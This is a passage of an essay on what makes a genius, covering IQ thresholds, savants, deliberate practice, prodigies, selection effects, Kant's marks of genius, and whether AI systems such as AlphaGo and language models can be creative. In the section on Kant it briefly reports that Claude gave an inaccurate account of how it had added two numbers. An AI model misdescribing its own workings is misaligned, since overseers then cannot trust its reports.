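Kell and Wai also compare people at different levels of worldly success. About 41 percent of United States senators had attended universities where the average student is in roughly the top 1 percent for test scores, compared with 21 percent of members of the House of Representatives. The figure was 43 percent for billionaires and 34 percent for people worth at least 30 million dollars. This is weaker evidence, because family money and connections help people get into both such universities and the Senate.

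### The threshold hypothesis

The figures for doctorates and patents show that higher intelligence is still an advantage above an IQ of 120, since everyone in the study was already far above that level. This contradicts Malcolm Gladwell, whom Kell and Wai quote as seeing no measurable real-world advantage beyond an IQ of around 120. Many writers share his belief that intelligence stops mattering above a certain level.

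The psychologist J. P. Guilford had proposed a narrower version that concerned creativity. He expected creativity to rise with IQ up to an IQ of about 120 and to be unrelated to it above that. In most tests of this idea, people have a few minutes for a task such as listing unusual uses for a brick, and raters count or judge their answers.

In 2005, Kyung Hee Kim combined 21 studies with a total of 45,880 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.17 between IQ and creativity scores, with no sign of a threshold. In 2013, Emanuel Jauk and colleagues tested 297 people and estimated from the data where the relationship changed, instead of assuming a break at an IQ of 120. Unlike Kim, they found a threshold at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas. For originality, it was about 100 by a lenient standard and about 120 by a stricter one. They found no threshold when they asked participants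 about creative achievements, such as published writing or inventions.

Only the last result bears on genius. Thinking of uses for a brick is very different from writing *King Lear*, and extra intelligence can stop helping on a short, easy task while still helping on a hard one. However, Jauk's sample was small and probably included nobody a biographer would call a genius.

Even a real threshold would only partly separate creativity from general ability. If nobody with an IQ below 120 could do great work, ability would still be necessary, but other qualities would determine which of the roughly one in eleven people above that level succeeded.

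### Savants

Savants, who have a remarkable skill alongside a serious disability, are the clearest human cases of ability in one area without general ability. Kim Peek, who partly inspired the film *Rain Man*, memorized thousands of books and could give the day of the week for almost any date. His measured IQ was 87, and he needed his father's help to dress. Stephen Wiltshire, who is autistic and did not speak fully until about age nine, draws detailed panoramas of cities from memory after a single helicopter flight.

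IQ scores may understate the general ability of some savants. In a 2007 study by Michelle Dawson and colleagues, 38 autistic children scored on average 30 percentile points higher on a test of completing visual patterns than on a standard IQ test that relied heavily on spoken questions. It is hard to explain all savants this way, because many really do struggle with ordinary problems.

The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a savant called Christopher, who could read and speak at least fifteen languages but could not look after himself. They taught him an invented language with some rules that no human language has. He learned the ordinary parts easily but could not work out a rule that put emphasis on the third word of a sentence.

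Savants prove that a person can have an extraordinary skill without high general ability. They mostly use it to remember, calculate or reproduce, as Zerah Colburn did with mental arithmetic, though some musical savants improvise and compose, and Wiltshire's drawings are admired as art. Still, no savant with low general ability is known to have changed a science or founded a school of art. A defender of Terman can say that originality at that level needs the general intellect that savants lack. A critic can answer that savants are rare and seldom get the training or opportunities that great work requires.

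### Chess skill and the effect of studying experts

Anders Ericsson claimed that IQ does not correlate with expert performance in chess, music, sport or medicine. He thought that general ability helps beginners, but that experts acquire specialized ways of remembering and planning that let them get around the limits of general ability. If he was right, greatness in a field might have little to do with *g*.

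Burgoyne and colleagues tested this in chess, where players have an objective rating, by combining 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated at about 0.24 with reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and at nearly the same level with general knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. Each of these abilities on its own accounted for about 6 percent of the differences in skill. Numerical ability correlated more strongly, at 0.35, and visual and spatial ability more weakly, at 0.13. The correlation with full IQ was only 0.10, which could be chance, but it was based on six results and rose to 0.24 when the researchers left out one small group of elite young players.

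Ericsson was wrong to say there is no correlation. He had a better case about experts, since the correlation with reasoning was 0.32 among unranked players but only 0.14 among ranked ones. But we would also expect a weak correlation among experts if ability mattered a great deal.

Kell and Wai give a parallel from basketball, where height has a trivial and sometimes negative correlation with performance among professionals. Height still matters, but the correlation is weak because nearly all the players are tall, and a short man who reaches the top leagues must have other gifts that make up for it.

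Statisticians call this range restriction, and its effect on a correlation is easy to calculate. Suppose again that ability and achievement correlate at 0.5 in the population, but researchers study only a group selected for high ability, whose IQs have a standard deviation of 4.5 points instead of the usual 15.

1. Differences in ability now produce a spread in achievement of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 population standard deviations.
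2. Everything else still produces a spread of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87.
3. The total spread is √(0.15² + 0.87²), or 0.88.
4. The correlation inside the group is 0.15 / 0.88, or 0.17.

Ability would explain 25 percent of the differences in achievement in the population but only 3 percent in this group. In both, 15 extra IQ points go with an extra half a standard deviation of achievement, but ability explains less in the group because hardly any two of its members are 15 points apart. Terman's successful and unsuccessful men came from a group of this kind.

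In chess, though, range restriction seems to account for only part of the drop. In the studies that reported full IQ, the players' scores had a standard deviation of 14.8, almost the same as in the general population. Chess ratings varied less than expected among ranked players, with a standard deviation of 148 points rather than the 200 on which the rating system is based. Correcting for that would raise the correlation of 0.14 to about 0.19, well short of 0.32. Ericsson's explanation may account for some of the rest. But expertise is confounded with age in these studies, because all the adults were ranked players and most of the children were not.

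The choice of database can also distort the findings. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compares the records of the International Chess Federation, which at first covered only master-level players, with those of the German federation, which cover all its members. A typical player first appears in the international records at around age ten, already quite strong, and then improves slowly, while players in the German records start as novices and improve much faster. A researcher who used only the international data would miss the early learning and everyone who gave up before becoming good.

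A correlation may also not hold outside the population that researchers measured, so evidence from people can't settle whether AI systems have a general factor in their benchmark scores.

### Practice

If practice alone could explain great achievement, general ability would explain little of it. The behaviourist John Watson thought practice was the most reasonable explanation even of genius. In 1993 Ericsson and colleagues gave the idea its modern form in a study of violinists at a Berlin music academy. By the age of 18, the best students had practised alone for an average of about 7,400 hours, good students for 5,300 and future music teachers for 3,400. Ericsson attributed the differences in skill to deliberate practice, meaning demanding exercises that target particular weaknesses and give the learner feedback.

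Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of deliberate practice in 2014. Practice accounted for 26 percent of the differences in performance in games, 21 percent in music, 18 percent in sport, 4 percent in education and less than 1 percent in the professions. They concluded that deliberate practice matters, but much less than Ericsson had argued.

Ericsson replied that many of the studies Macnamara and colleagues used had counted group lessons, matches or other experience that did not meet his definition of deliberate practice. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell reanalyzed only the studies they considered suitable. The share of differences in performance explained by practice rose to 29 percent, or 61 percent after a correction for measurement error. The first figure is close to what Macnamara and colleagues had found for games and music. The second depends on how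 unreliable people's memories of their practice are, and still leaves more than a third of the differences unexplained.

We also can't tell from one person's hours of practice how well someone else would have done with the same hours. Children who learn quickly may enjoy practising more and get better teachers, so their ability may partly explain how much they practise. Hambrick and Burgoyne (2019), in *Beyond nature vs. nurture in expertise research*, argue that limits on performance remain even after long and intensive training, and that genes contribute to the differences between people's limits. That seems likely, but it doesn't prove Terman's view, because the differences in performance that practice doesn't explain could come from special talents, personality, good teaching or luck as well as from *g*.

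### Prodigies and the best adults

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 leading adult performers, including Nobel laureates, composers, athletes and chess players. They report that outstanding young performers and outstanding adults are nearly 90 percent different people. One might expect more of the best adults to be former prodigies, since a powerful general intellect should appear early.

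In sport, 18 percent of international junior athletes went on to compete internationally as adults, and 28 percent of international adult athletes had been international juniors. For every 100 juniors, the 18 who also competed as adults make up 28 percent of the adult group, so that group has about 64 people. The two groups together contain 100 + 64 − 18 = 146 people, and 18 of them, or 12 percent, belong to both.

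Early success can be an excellent predictor of adult success even when few top adults were top juniors. Güllich and colleagues estimate that the odds of becoming an international adult athlete were 49 times as high for international juniors as for everyone else in their sport. But more than 99 percent of young athletes never reach that junior level, and this group is so large that it produces most of the champions, even though each member has only a small chance.

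Another problem with their comparison of intelligence and income is that the groups differ in size. They report that the top 1 percent of children on cognitive tests and the top 5 percent of adult earners are 99 percent different people. Even if all those children had become top earners, the groups would be 80 percent different, because the second is five times as large. Still, an overlap of 1 percent is about what chance would produce, so the tests hardly predicted high pay in these data. The tests may have predicted other things better, since many able people in their thirties are junior academics.

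More surprisingly, Güllich and colleagues claim that the very best adults had been worse than their rivals when young. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry started with less impressive citation records than nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three had been rated 62 points lower at 14 than those who reached fourth to tenth place, although this comparison involves only 24 players. Laureates were also more likely than winners of national awards to have worked or trained in other fields. The researchers suggest that wide experience may help people find the field that suits them, make them better learners or protect them from burnout.

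Critics suspect that the selection of elite performers produced the pattern. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes the geneticist Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. Güllich and colleagues had answered a simpler objection, arguing that neither range restriction nor regression to the mean would explain a negative correlation. They are right that in the standard model both can weaken a correlation but not change its sign, but other kinds of selection can reverse it.

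Imagine 100 people with scores from 1 to 3 for their performance in youth and again as adults.

| | Adult score 1 | Adult score 2 | Adult score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Youth score 1** | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| **Youth score 2** | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| **Youth score 3** | 4 | 8 | 20 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.5. Suppose the elite are the 36 people whose scores add up to at least 5. The eight with a youth score of 2 all have an adult score of 3, since they would not have qualified otherwise. Of the 28 with a youth score of 3, eight have an adult score of only 2. Within the elite, people with lower youth scores therefore have higher adult scores on average, and selection alone has changed the correlation to −0.29.

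If researchers pick people by adult score alone, this table shows no such reversal. The dispute is therefore about whether early success helps people get into the samples, for example by winning them a place at an academy or a reputation that later leads to a nomination. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint that uses simulations and career data from chess and athletics, finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse the predictors of success, and that the result depends heavily on how narrowly researchers define the elite. Güllich and colleagues have shown that most great performers were not prodigies, but not that being a prodigy is a disadvantage.

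Neither result is strong evidence against Terman's claim, because youth ratings in chess or sport measure skill in one field rather than general ability. A child with high general ability and several interests might well be behind a specialist at 14 and overtake him later.

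## Genius as a way of creating

Galton and Terman both put geniuses at the top of a scale that includes everyone. Immanuel Kant thought genius was different in kind. He argued that even the ablest pupil could fail to be a genius, because pupils learn by imitation and genius is the opposite of imitation. If genius is a way of creating, two people could produce equally good work and only one of them be a genius, because of how each made it.

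### Kant's four marks of genius

Kant argues in *The Critique of Judgement* that fine art needs rules, since otherwise its products would be accidents. But nobody can prove that a poem is beautiful by showing that it follows a rule, so the poet cannot have worked from a formula for beauty. Kant concludes that the rule has to come from the poet's own nature. He defines genius as the inborn talent "through which nature gives the rule to art", and derives four marks of genius from this.

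1. Geniuses are original. They make things for which no definite rule exists, which takes more than cleverness at learning.
2. Their works serve as models. Nonsense can be original too, so Kant requires works that other people can use as a standard.
3. They cannot explain how they do it. They don't know where their ideas came from, and they can't produce more at will or teach anyone a method.
4. They work in fine art, not in science.

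Kant thought that genius supplies rich material but that an artist needs training to give it form. He mocked people who break rules for the sake of it, comparing them to riders who think they look finer on a bad-tempered horse than on a trained one. Taste, or judgement about beauty, "severely clips" the wings of genius, and if the two conflict in a work, Kant would rather give up some of the genius. A program that produced many strange images but could not tell the good ones from the bad would therefore lack taste, which he considered more important to beauty than genius.

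He also tried to explain why a poem can be correct and pretty but still have no soul. In his view, a work has soul when its images prompt more thought than any definition could contain. Jupiter's eagle, with lightning in its claws, makes people think about majesty in ways that the words "powerful king" do not. Readers who find AI-written verse competent but lifeless make much the same complaint.

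### Why Kant denied the title to Newton

Kant argued that a student can learn all of Newton's work because Newton could show every step from the elements of geometry to his deepest discoveries, whereas Homer could not show anyone how his ideas came together because he did not know himself. Kant inferred that the greatest scientific discoverer differs only in degree from the hardest-working apprentice, while a great poet differs from both in kind. He did not mean this as an insult to scientists, and wrote that science keeps advancing while art had probably reached its limit long ago.

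Anyone who uses Kant's argument to deny that a machine can be a scientific genius must also deny that Newton was one, and Einstein too, since physics students learn general relativity every year. If discovery differs from diligent learning only in degree, Kant also gives no reason why a machine that learns diligently could not make the greatest discoveries.

One could reply that Kant confused presenting a discovery with making it. Newton's proofs show why his results hold, but he could not have taught anyone to come up with universal gravitation. If the third mark concerns how an idea arose, Newton meets it, as Homer does.

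Language models also pass the test of being unable to explain their own methods. In 2025 Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and it said it had carried the one. It had actually combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate, exact calculation of the last digit. Most people can't explain how they recognize a face, either. This inability is too common to be a sign of genius, though a Kantian could still say that every genius has it.

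Ge and Ziche (2025), in *Will artificial intelligence be a genius painter?*, avoid the problem with Newton by discussing only art. They use Kant's distinction between the blockhead, who can only learn and follow; the great mind, who adds something of his own by methods that others could have learned; and the genius. They conclude that AI painting programs can reach the level of great minds but not of geniuses, and can make art in general but not beautiful art.

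That is a fair description of a program that mixes known styles on request, but it is harder to defend as a limit on all AI. Learning from existing pictures can't disqualify a program, because human painters do that too, and Kant himself thought that one genius's example awakens the next. His definition of art as something made freely, by a will that acts on reasons, provides a better reason. Bees build regular honeycombs, but he says people call them works of art only by analogy, because bees do not deliberate. If AI programs are like bees in this respect, their pictures are not art, and the question of genius does not arise.

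### Agency and curiosity

Modern philosophers also exclude the bees, but from creativity in general, including creativity in science. Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over some paints in a studio, which happen to land on a canvas and form a beautiful, original painting. The painting is new and valuable, but the person has not been creative, and Gaut says the same of an oyster that makes a pearl. He concludes that creativity requires agency, meaning action that comes from beliefs and desires. Other philosophers add that "creative" is a word of praise, and that people deserve praise only for things they are responsible for.

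In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) want to drop the requirement that a creator act from conscious intentions. They show that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news since about 2017, and argue that a theory of creativity should fit the way people talk. The increase is weak evidence, as they partly admit, because someone who writes that creative AI is impossible also adds to the count.

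Their account of the spilled paint is more persuasive. They propose that calling someone creative means crediting them with an ability, an internal organization that could produce new, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances too. Intentions are good evidence of that ability, but other evidence can be enough. The walker doesn't show this ability, since the next accident would probably just make a mess. A system that produces good pictures from thousands of different requests shows it, whether or not the system has conscious intentions.

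On the ability view of creativity, trees and evolution might count as creative. Pearson and colleagues accept this, noting that some experts already describe them that way. Few people would call a tree a genius, however. "Genius" is stronger praise than "creative", so someone could accept the ability view and still insist that a genius must be responsible for the work.

Gaut also requires flair, his term for a cluster of capacities that he thinks AI lacks, although *Can AI Create with flair?* argues that AI could have it. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard adds curiosity as a condition. She compares two carpenters who each build a beautiful doll's house. One follows a plan from a library book exactly. The other starts with a vague idea, tries things out and ends up with a house she could not have foreseen. Brainard counts only the second as creative, because she was exploring.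 In *What is Creativity?* she argues that successful exploration without a formula is the core of creativity in both art and science. She grants that AI models produce new and perhaps valuable things, but denies that they have any motive to find things out.

Brainard wrote in the summer of 2023 and limited her claim to the models of that time. One weakness she mentions is that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had nothing like a scratchpad for working through a problem. Newer models write out pages of reasoning and revise it before they answer. That makes their work look more like the second carpenter's, but it does not show that they want to know anything.

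Engineers can also build a crude substitute for curiosity by rewarding a program whenever it encounters something it failed to predict. Such a program will explore a maze with no other instructions. In 2018, OpenAI researchers found that it could get stuck in front of a virtual television that changed channels at random, because it could never learn to predict the next channel. A curious child would get bored with the television, so real curiosity seems to include some sense of what is worth knowing.

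It is also unclear how much curiosity human creators need. Samuel Johnson wrote his novel *Rasselas* in the evenings of one week to pay for his mother's funeral. Brainard requires only that curiosity be part of the motive, so she can say that Johnson must also have wanted to see where the story would go. But a critic can judge that only from how he wrote, and could look for the same evidence in how a machine works.

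### Halina on AlphaGo and insight

Psychologists can't ask a raven about its motives, so they have found other ways to recognize insight in animals. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, applies their standards to a machine. In one experiment, food hung from a perch on a string, too far down for a raven to reach. After a few pecks at the string, one bird that had never practised the task pulled up a length, held it under its foot, and repeated this until it had the food. Psychologists look for two capacities behind such feats: trying out actions mentally, and a general understanding of objects that carries over to unfamiliar problems.

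Halina's machine is AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A Go player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, so no computer can examine every line of play. AlphaGo instead chooses a move in three stages.

1. A neural network trained on 28.4 million positions from expert games, and then on games against earlier versions of itself, suggests promising moves.
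2. The program plays out many imaginary continuations, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. A second network helps by estimating who is winning.
3. The program plays the move that it has explored most often.

Halina argues that this is a form of trying out actions in the head. AlphaGo tests moves before playing them, including some that its training would not have favored. But it fails the other half of the test because it cannot adapt to a change in the rules. Tibetan Go, for example, gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners. A human player can adjust after hearing the rule once, but AlphaGo cannot, because everything it has learned concerns the standard game. Language models are not confined to one game, so this failure does not apply to them.

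AlphaGo therefore lacks the kind of insight that animals show, but Halina thinks there is a compelling case for crediting it with the most radical kind of creativity.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden distinguishes three ways of producing a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted way of thinking, as when a composer writes another fugue. Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking itself, so that people can have ideas that made no sense before. When nineteenth-century mathematicians gave up Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, triangles whose angles do not add up to 180 degrees went from impossible to ordinary. Kant's genius, who makes a new rule, shows transformational creativity.

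Go players used to learn the proverb that the second line from the edge is the route to defeat. AlphaGo sometimes crawled along the second line for a sequence of moves and won. Players now study that sequence, so AlphaGo's play has become a model for others, as Kant's second mark requires. Lee Sedol said the program had shown him that moves people thought creative were conventional. Boden uses the term "conceptual space" for a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. Halina argues that AlphaGo transformed the conceptual space that Go players shared.

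Wolf disagrees. He thinks AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee, move 37, was still a straight-A student's answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go, and that the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent Go.

They disagree about whether the space lies in the rules of the game or in the players' thinking. Halina's answer fits Einstein better. He changed how physicists thought about the laws of nature, not the laws themselves, much as AlphaGo changed how players thought about a game whose rules stayed the same. Wolf partly concedes this when he says that games, unlike nature, are human constructs. But Einstein also gave physicists new concepts and explained them, while AlphaGo only made moves, and human players had to work out what was good about them.

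### Wolf's argument about good students

Wolf's complaint about AI systems amounts to an argument in four steps.

1. The greatest advances come from people who doubt what everyone believes or ask what nobody has dared to ask.
2. Skill at answering set questions is a different thing, and may even get in the way.
3. Developers train and grade AI models on set questions, and make them agreeable.
4. Better models will therefore be better students and not Einsteins, unless developers start to reward something else.

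The argument depends on its second step. If the ability to answer very hard questions also brings the ability to doubt and ask questions, developers will get that ability without aiming for it.

Wolf's historical examples do not separate the two as clearly as he needs. He describes Copernicus as going against all the knowledge of his day or, in AI terms, against his entire training data. But Copernicus had read that some ancient Greeks believed the earth moved, and he cited them in the dedication of his book. He took up an old minority opinion and spent decades working out the mathematics.

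Wolf's other main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned into a tool for editing genes. Wolf says biologists had understood the defence for 25 years before anyone thought of using it this way, but although they first noticed the odd stretches of DNA in 1987, they did not demonstrate that bacteria use them for immunity until 2007, five years before Doudna and Charpentier published their method. Finding a brilliant use for a fairly recent discovery is closer to combinational creativity than to overthrowing a belief, and it took the kind of knowledge that good students have.

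Wolf also claimed in early 2025 that language models had produced no new knowledge and only filled gaps between things people already knew. That claim soon became outdated. Live Science reports that in 2026 an OpenAI system found a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for decades. So an AI system can refute a great mathematician's guess. But Erdős had asked the question, and Wolf can fairly say that he was talking about asking questions.

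Wolf gives a reason in *Fortune* for expecting models to be conventional: in discovery and in art, people want the most interesting result, not the most likely one. Learning to predict text pushes a model towards likely outputs, but its later training rewards correct answers, however unlikely, which weakens this argument.

A deeper problem is that daring is easy. Anyone can ask a model to list a hundred things that all physicists believe and to suppose that each is false. Physics departments get plenty of letters from amateurs who think Einstein was wrong, but these amateurs lack a sense of which accepted belief is worth doubting. Einstein doubted absolute time and kept Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, and the opposite choice would have failed.

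Wolf suggests testing for this by describing a field to a model as it stood just before a discovery the model cannot have read about, then checking whether it generates the right questions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a version using physics from before 1905, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*.

### Zahavy's argument about the missing jump

Wolf describes what AI models fail to do. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, tries to explain why they fail. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three forms, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans.

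| Form | What the reasoner knows | What the reasoner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in the bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans are from the bag |

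Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Abduction is a guess at what would explain the facts, and Zahavy thinks language models have no mechanism for the kind of guess that led to general relativity.

1. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and Einstein had almost none. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which is why all bodies fall alike. The one known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, which takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Astronomers blamed it on an unseen planet.
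2. Deduction works out the consequences of axioms, so it cannot supply new ones.
3. Einstein therefore reached his new axiom by abduction. He imagined a man falling from a roof, who would feel no weight, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see everything he dropped fall to the floor at the same rate. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are, locally, the same thing.
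4. To do this, he had to simulate physical experience, which language models cannot do because they only handle words about the world.
5. A language model that knew everything Einstein knew could therefore not have invented general relativity.

Zahavy concedes that a model could have noticed that Newton's physics conflicts with Maxwell's. He thinks it could plausibly have derived the final equations from Einstein's assumptions, and might also have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, Einstein and Marcel Grossmann dropped nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed that these did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity.

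The first three steps show at most that Einstein made a leap, so the argument depends on the fourth, the only step that gives a reason why a language model couldn't make such a leap.

The word "abduction" covers two very different things. A doctor who sees a rash and infers measles is choosing from a list of known diseases, and language models do this all the time. Einstein, by contrast, had to invent the rule itself. But Zahavy accepts that the puzzles in the benchmark ARC-AGI also require an abductive leap to a hidden rule, from only two to five pairs of coloured grids. In July 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, verified that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on the original version. So language models can make at least small abductive leaps, and Zahavy's claim has to be that they can't make the ones that depend on imagined physical experience.

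Einstein's leap may not depend on having felt a fall. Call the mass that resists a push *m*<sub>i</sub>, the mass that gravity pulls on *m*<sub>g</sub>, and the strength of gravity *g*. A falling body then accelerates at (*m*<sub>g</sub>/*m*<sub>i</sub>) × *g*. In a box that accelerates through empty space at *g*, every dropped body approaches the floor at exactly *g*. If the two masses are equal, the two results are the same, and nobody inside the box can tell from falling bodies whether it is accelerating or standing on a planet. Einstein's leap was to suppose that no other experiment, even one with light, could tell them apart either. A reasoner could state and consider that guess without the experience of falling.

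Einstein said that he arrived at general relativity by picturing a falling man, and there is no reason to doubt him, though he wrote his account of this "happiest thought" more than ten years later. But the fact that he made the discovery this way does not show that it was the only way. It is also hard to think of a sensation that would have helped with some other discoveries in physics. In 1928 Paul Dirac looked for an equation for the electron that would satisfy both quantum theory and special relativity, and the extra solutions of the equation he found led him to predict antimatter.

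The first step is also less secure than it seems. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Einstein could tell from this contradiction that something was wrong, even though the measurements did not show it. Zahavy replies that finding an error is different from fixing it. That is true, but a contradiction also narrows the possible fixes.

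Even if he is right, his argument does not show a limit on AI as a whole. He proposes filling the gap with interactive world models, such as DeepMind's Genie, which generate an environment that an AI system can act in. He also says he tailored the proposal to the physical sciences. He thinks the leap in mathematics would have to draw on something other than physical sensation, so his case against language models does not straightforwardly apply to the mathematical results of 2026.

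### Understanding and judgement

A different objection to those results is that a proof nobody understands is not much of an achievement. The Week puts the Riemann proof at 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at twenty pages a day.

In Live Science, the mathematician Kit Yates gives an example of correct mathematics without insight. A program could prove that if a number is divisible by two, its square is divisible by four, then that if a number is divisible by three, its square is divisible by nine, and so on. A person with some judgement would notice that these are all cases of one theorem and prove it once, by showing that if *n* = *km*, then *n*² = *k*²*m*². Yates thinks AI could produce hundreds of thousands of such variations, faster than mathematicians could check them.

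The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, goes further and denies that the Riemann proof is mathematics at all. She compares it to inventing a helicopter that can fly to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph of engineering but have nothing to do with mountaineering. A French pilot, Didier Delsalle, landed a helicopter on the summit in 2005, and nobody counts that as a climb.

Her comparison is incomplete because mathematicians value knowing what is at the top as well as the climb. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and any valid proof of it, however ugly, would remove that assumption from all of them. Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. Many disliked the proof because it did not explain why four colours suffice,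 but they came to accept the theorem.

These complaints mostly concern what people understand. A critic who denies that an AI system is a genius has to show something different, that the system does not understand its own proof. A proof's length is poor evidence either way, because formal proofs spell out steps that people would skip. Yates suggests a better test for students, which is to find out in conversation whether they can defend an argument and connect it to other ideas. Mathematicians could test Claude the same way. If it could briefly explain why the hypothesis is true and use the central idea to prove something else, it would be hard to maintain that it did not understand the proof.

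It is also odd to demand an explanation from a genius if Kant was right that geniuses can't give one. Ramanujan often had no proof of his formulas that Hardy could accept, and said that a goddess had revealed some of them to him. Hardy did not think less of his talent for that, because he could see that the results were deep and kept turning out to be true. So if an AI system couldn't explain a proof, that would count against it as a mathematician but would not settle whether it was a genius.

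Judgement about what matters is a more serious demand, because Wolf's daring questioner needs it too. Some critics turn it into a demand for great questions. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who told him that AI can't be truly creative, since no AI has posed a question to match the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that a question gains such prestige through a social process that takes years. The best AI models have been able to do independent research in mathematics for less than a year, so they fail the test almost by definition.

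The history of the Riemann hypothesis supports him. Bernhard Riemann mentioned it in 1859, called it very probable, and set it aside because he did not need it for his immediate purpose. David Hilbert did not put it on his list of problems for the new century until 41 years later. Some questions attract attention much faster. In 1971 Stephen Cook posed the central problem of computer science, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Within a year Richard Karp had linked 21 well-known problems to it.

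Häggström's reply would therefore succeed if Wolf had demanded famous questions, but Wolf asked only for good ones. Specialists can often recognize a promising question long before it becomes famous. They could rank open problems posed by AI systems and by mathematicians, without knowing who posed each one, by how much they would like to know the answer.

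## Genius as a title that others confer

Specialists who ranked anonymous questions would still have to decide which ones were good. If genius is a title that others confer, these decisions create genius rather than detect it, much as a monarch creates a knight, so nobody could be an undiscovered genius.

### Csikszentmihalyi's model of creativity

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi developed the best-known version of this idea from 1988 onwards, though he applied it to creativity rather than genius. He thought psychologists should ask where creativity is before asking what it is, and he did not think it was inside one person's head. In his model, an idea becomes creative in four steps.

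1. A person learns a domain, which is a body of knowledge with its own symbols and rules, such as number theory or jazz.
2. The person produces something that departs from what the domain already contains.
3. The domain's gatekeepers, whom Csikszentmihalyi calls the field, decide whether to accept the change. In mathematics they are mostly editors, referees and other specialists, and in painting they are critics, dealers and curators.
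4. If they accept it, the change becomes part of the domain and the next generation learns it.

An idea counts as creative only if it gets through all four steps. Csikszentmihalyi accepted the odd consequence that Raphael was creative in the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, when critics admired him, but not in between.

The model is good at explaining why great work clusters in a few places. Florence produced an unusual amount of great art between 1400 and 1425, though the city probably did not suddenly have more gifted children. Csikszentmihalyi pointed out that artists had just rediscovered Roman methods of building and sculpture, and rich bankers and guilds were competing to commission work. He distinguished creativity from genius. He suggested that a genius might be someone both brilliant and creative, and thought people could change a culture without being geniuses.

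The journalist Helen Lewis applies a similar idea to genius itself in *The Genius Myth* (2025). She argues that the people a society calls geniuses show what it values, and that the title usually goes to those with a good story, such as the lonely rebel or the tortured artist. These stories leave out collaborators, wives and luck. Lewis also thinks the title does harm, because admirers excuse a genius's cruelty and trust him on subjects he knows nothing about. One of her examples is William Shockley, who used his fame in physics to promote racist theories about intelligence. She would rather use the word for particular works and moments than for people.

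Lewis makes a strong case that storytelling affects who gets the title, but that doesn't mean the title rests on storytelling alone. Shockley's views on race were worthless, but physicists had good reason to honour him for the transistor.

### Simultaneous discovery

If someone else would soon have made the same discovery, the title of genius seems to reward being first. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and four astronomers discovered sunspots at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention needs both able people and existing parts to build on. Nobody could invent the steamboat before there were boats and steam engines. Since every generation has able people, they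 thought the parts mostly determine when an invention comes.

Robert Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, studied 264 cases in which two or more people independently made the same discovery. He did the work with Elinor Barber and reported the results in 1961. Two people had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, four in 17, and between five and nine in the remaining 17. He suspected that most discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if rivals hadn't dropped their projects after reading that someone had finished first.

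The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a particular discovery. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the ratio of triple to double discoveries is a third of the average number of discoverers per discovery. Merton's ratio is 51/179, or 0.28, so the average is about 0.85. At that average, nobody makes 43 percent of the possible discoveries, one person makes 36 percent, and two or more people make 21 percent. Dean Keith Simonton used this kind of model to argue that simultaneous discoveries do not show that discoveries are inevitable. But the model is too simple. It predicts fewer than one case with six discoverers, and Merton counted eight such cases, so some discoveries must have been much closer to inevitable than others.

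Merton examined about 400 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's 661 papers and found at least 32 discoveries that other people had also made. It had taken 30 other people to make them, including Helmholtz and Rayleigh, who were great scientists themselves. Merton therefore kept the idea of genius, defining a scientific genius as someone who does alone what would otherwise take a considerable number of others. Other scientists might have made Kelvin's discoveries without him, but it would have taken longer and needed more people. This definition does not depend on whether anyone calls Kelvin a genius, so the best-known evidence for the social view also provides a way to measure genius independently of that view.

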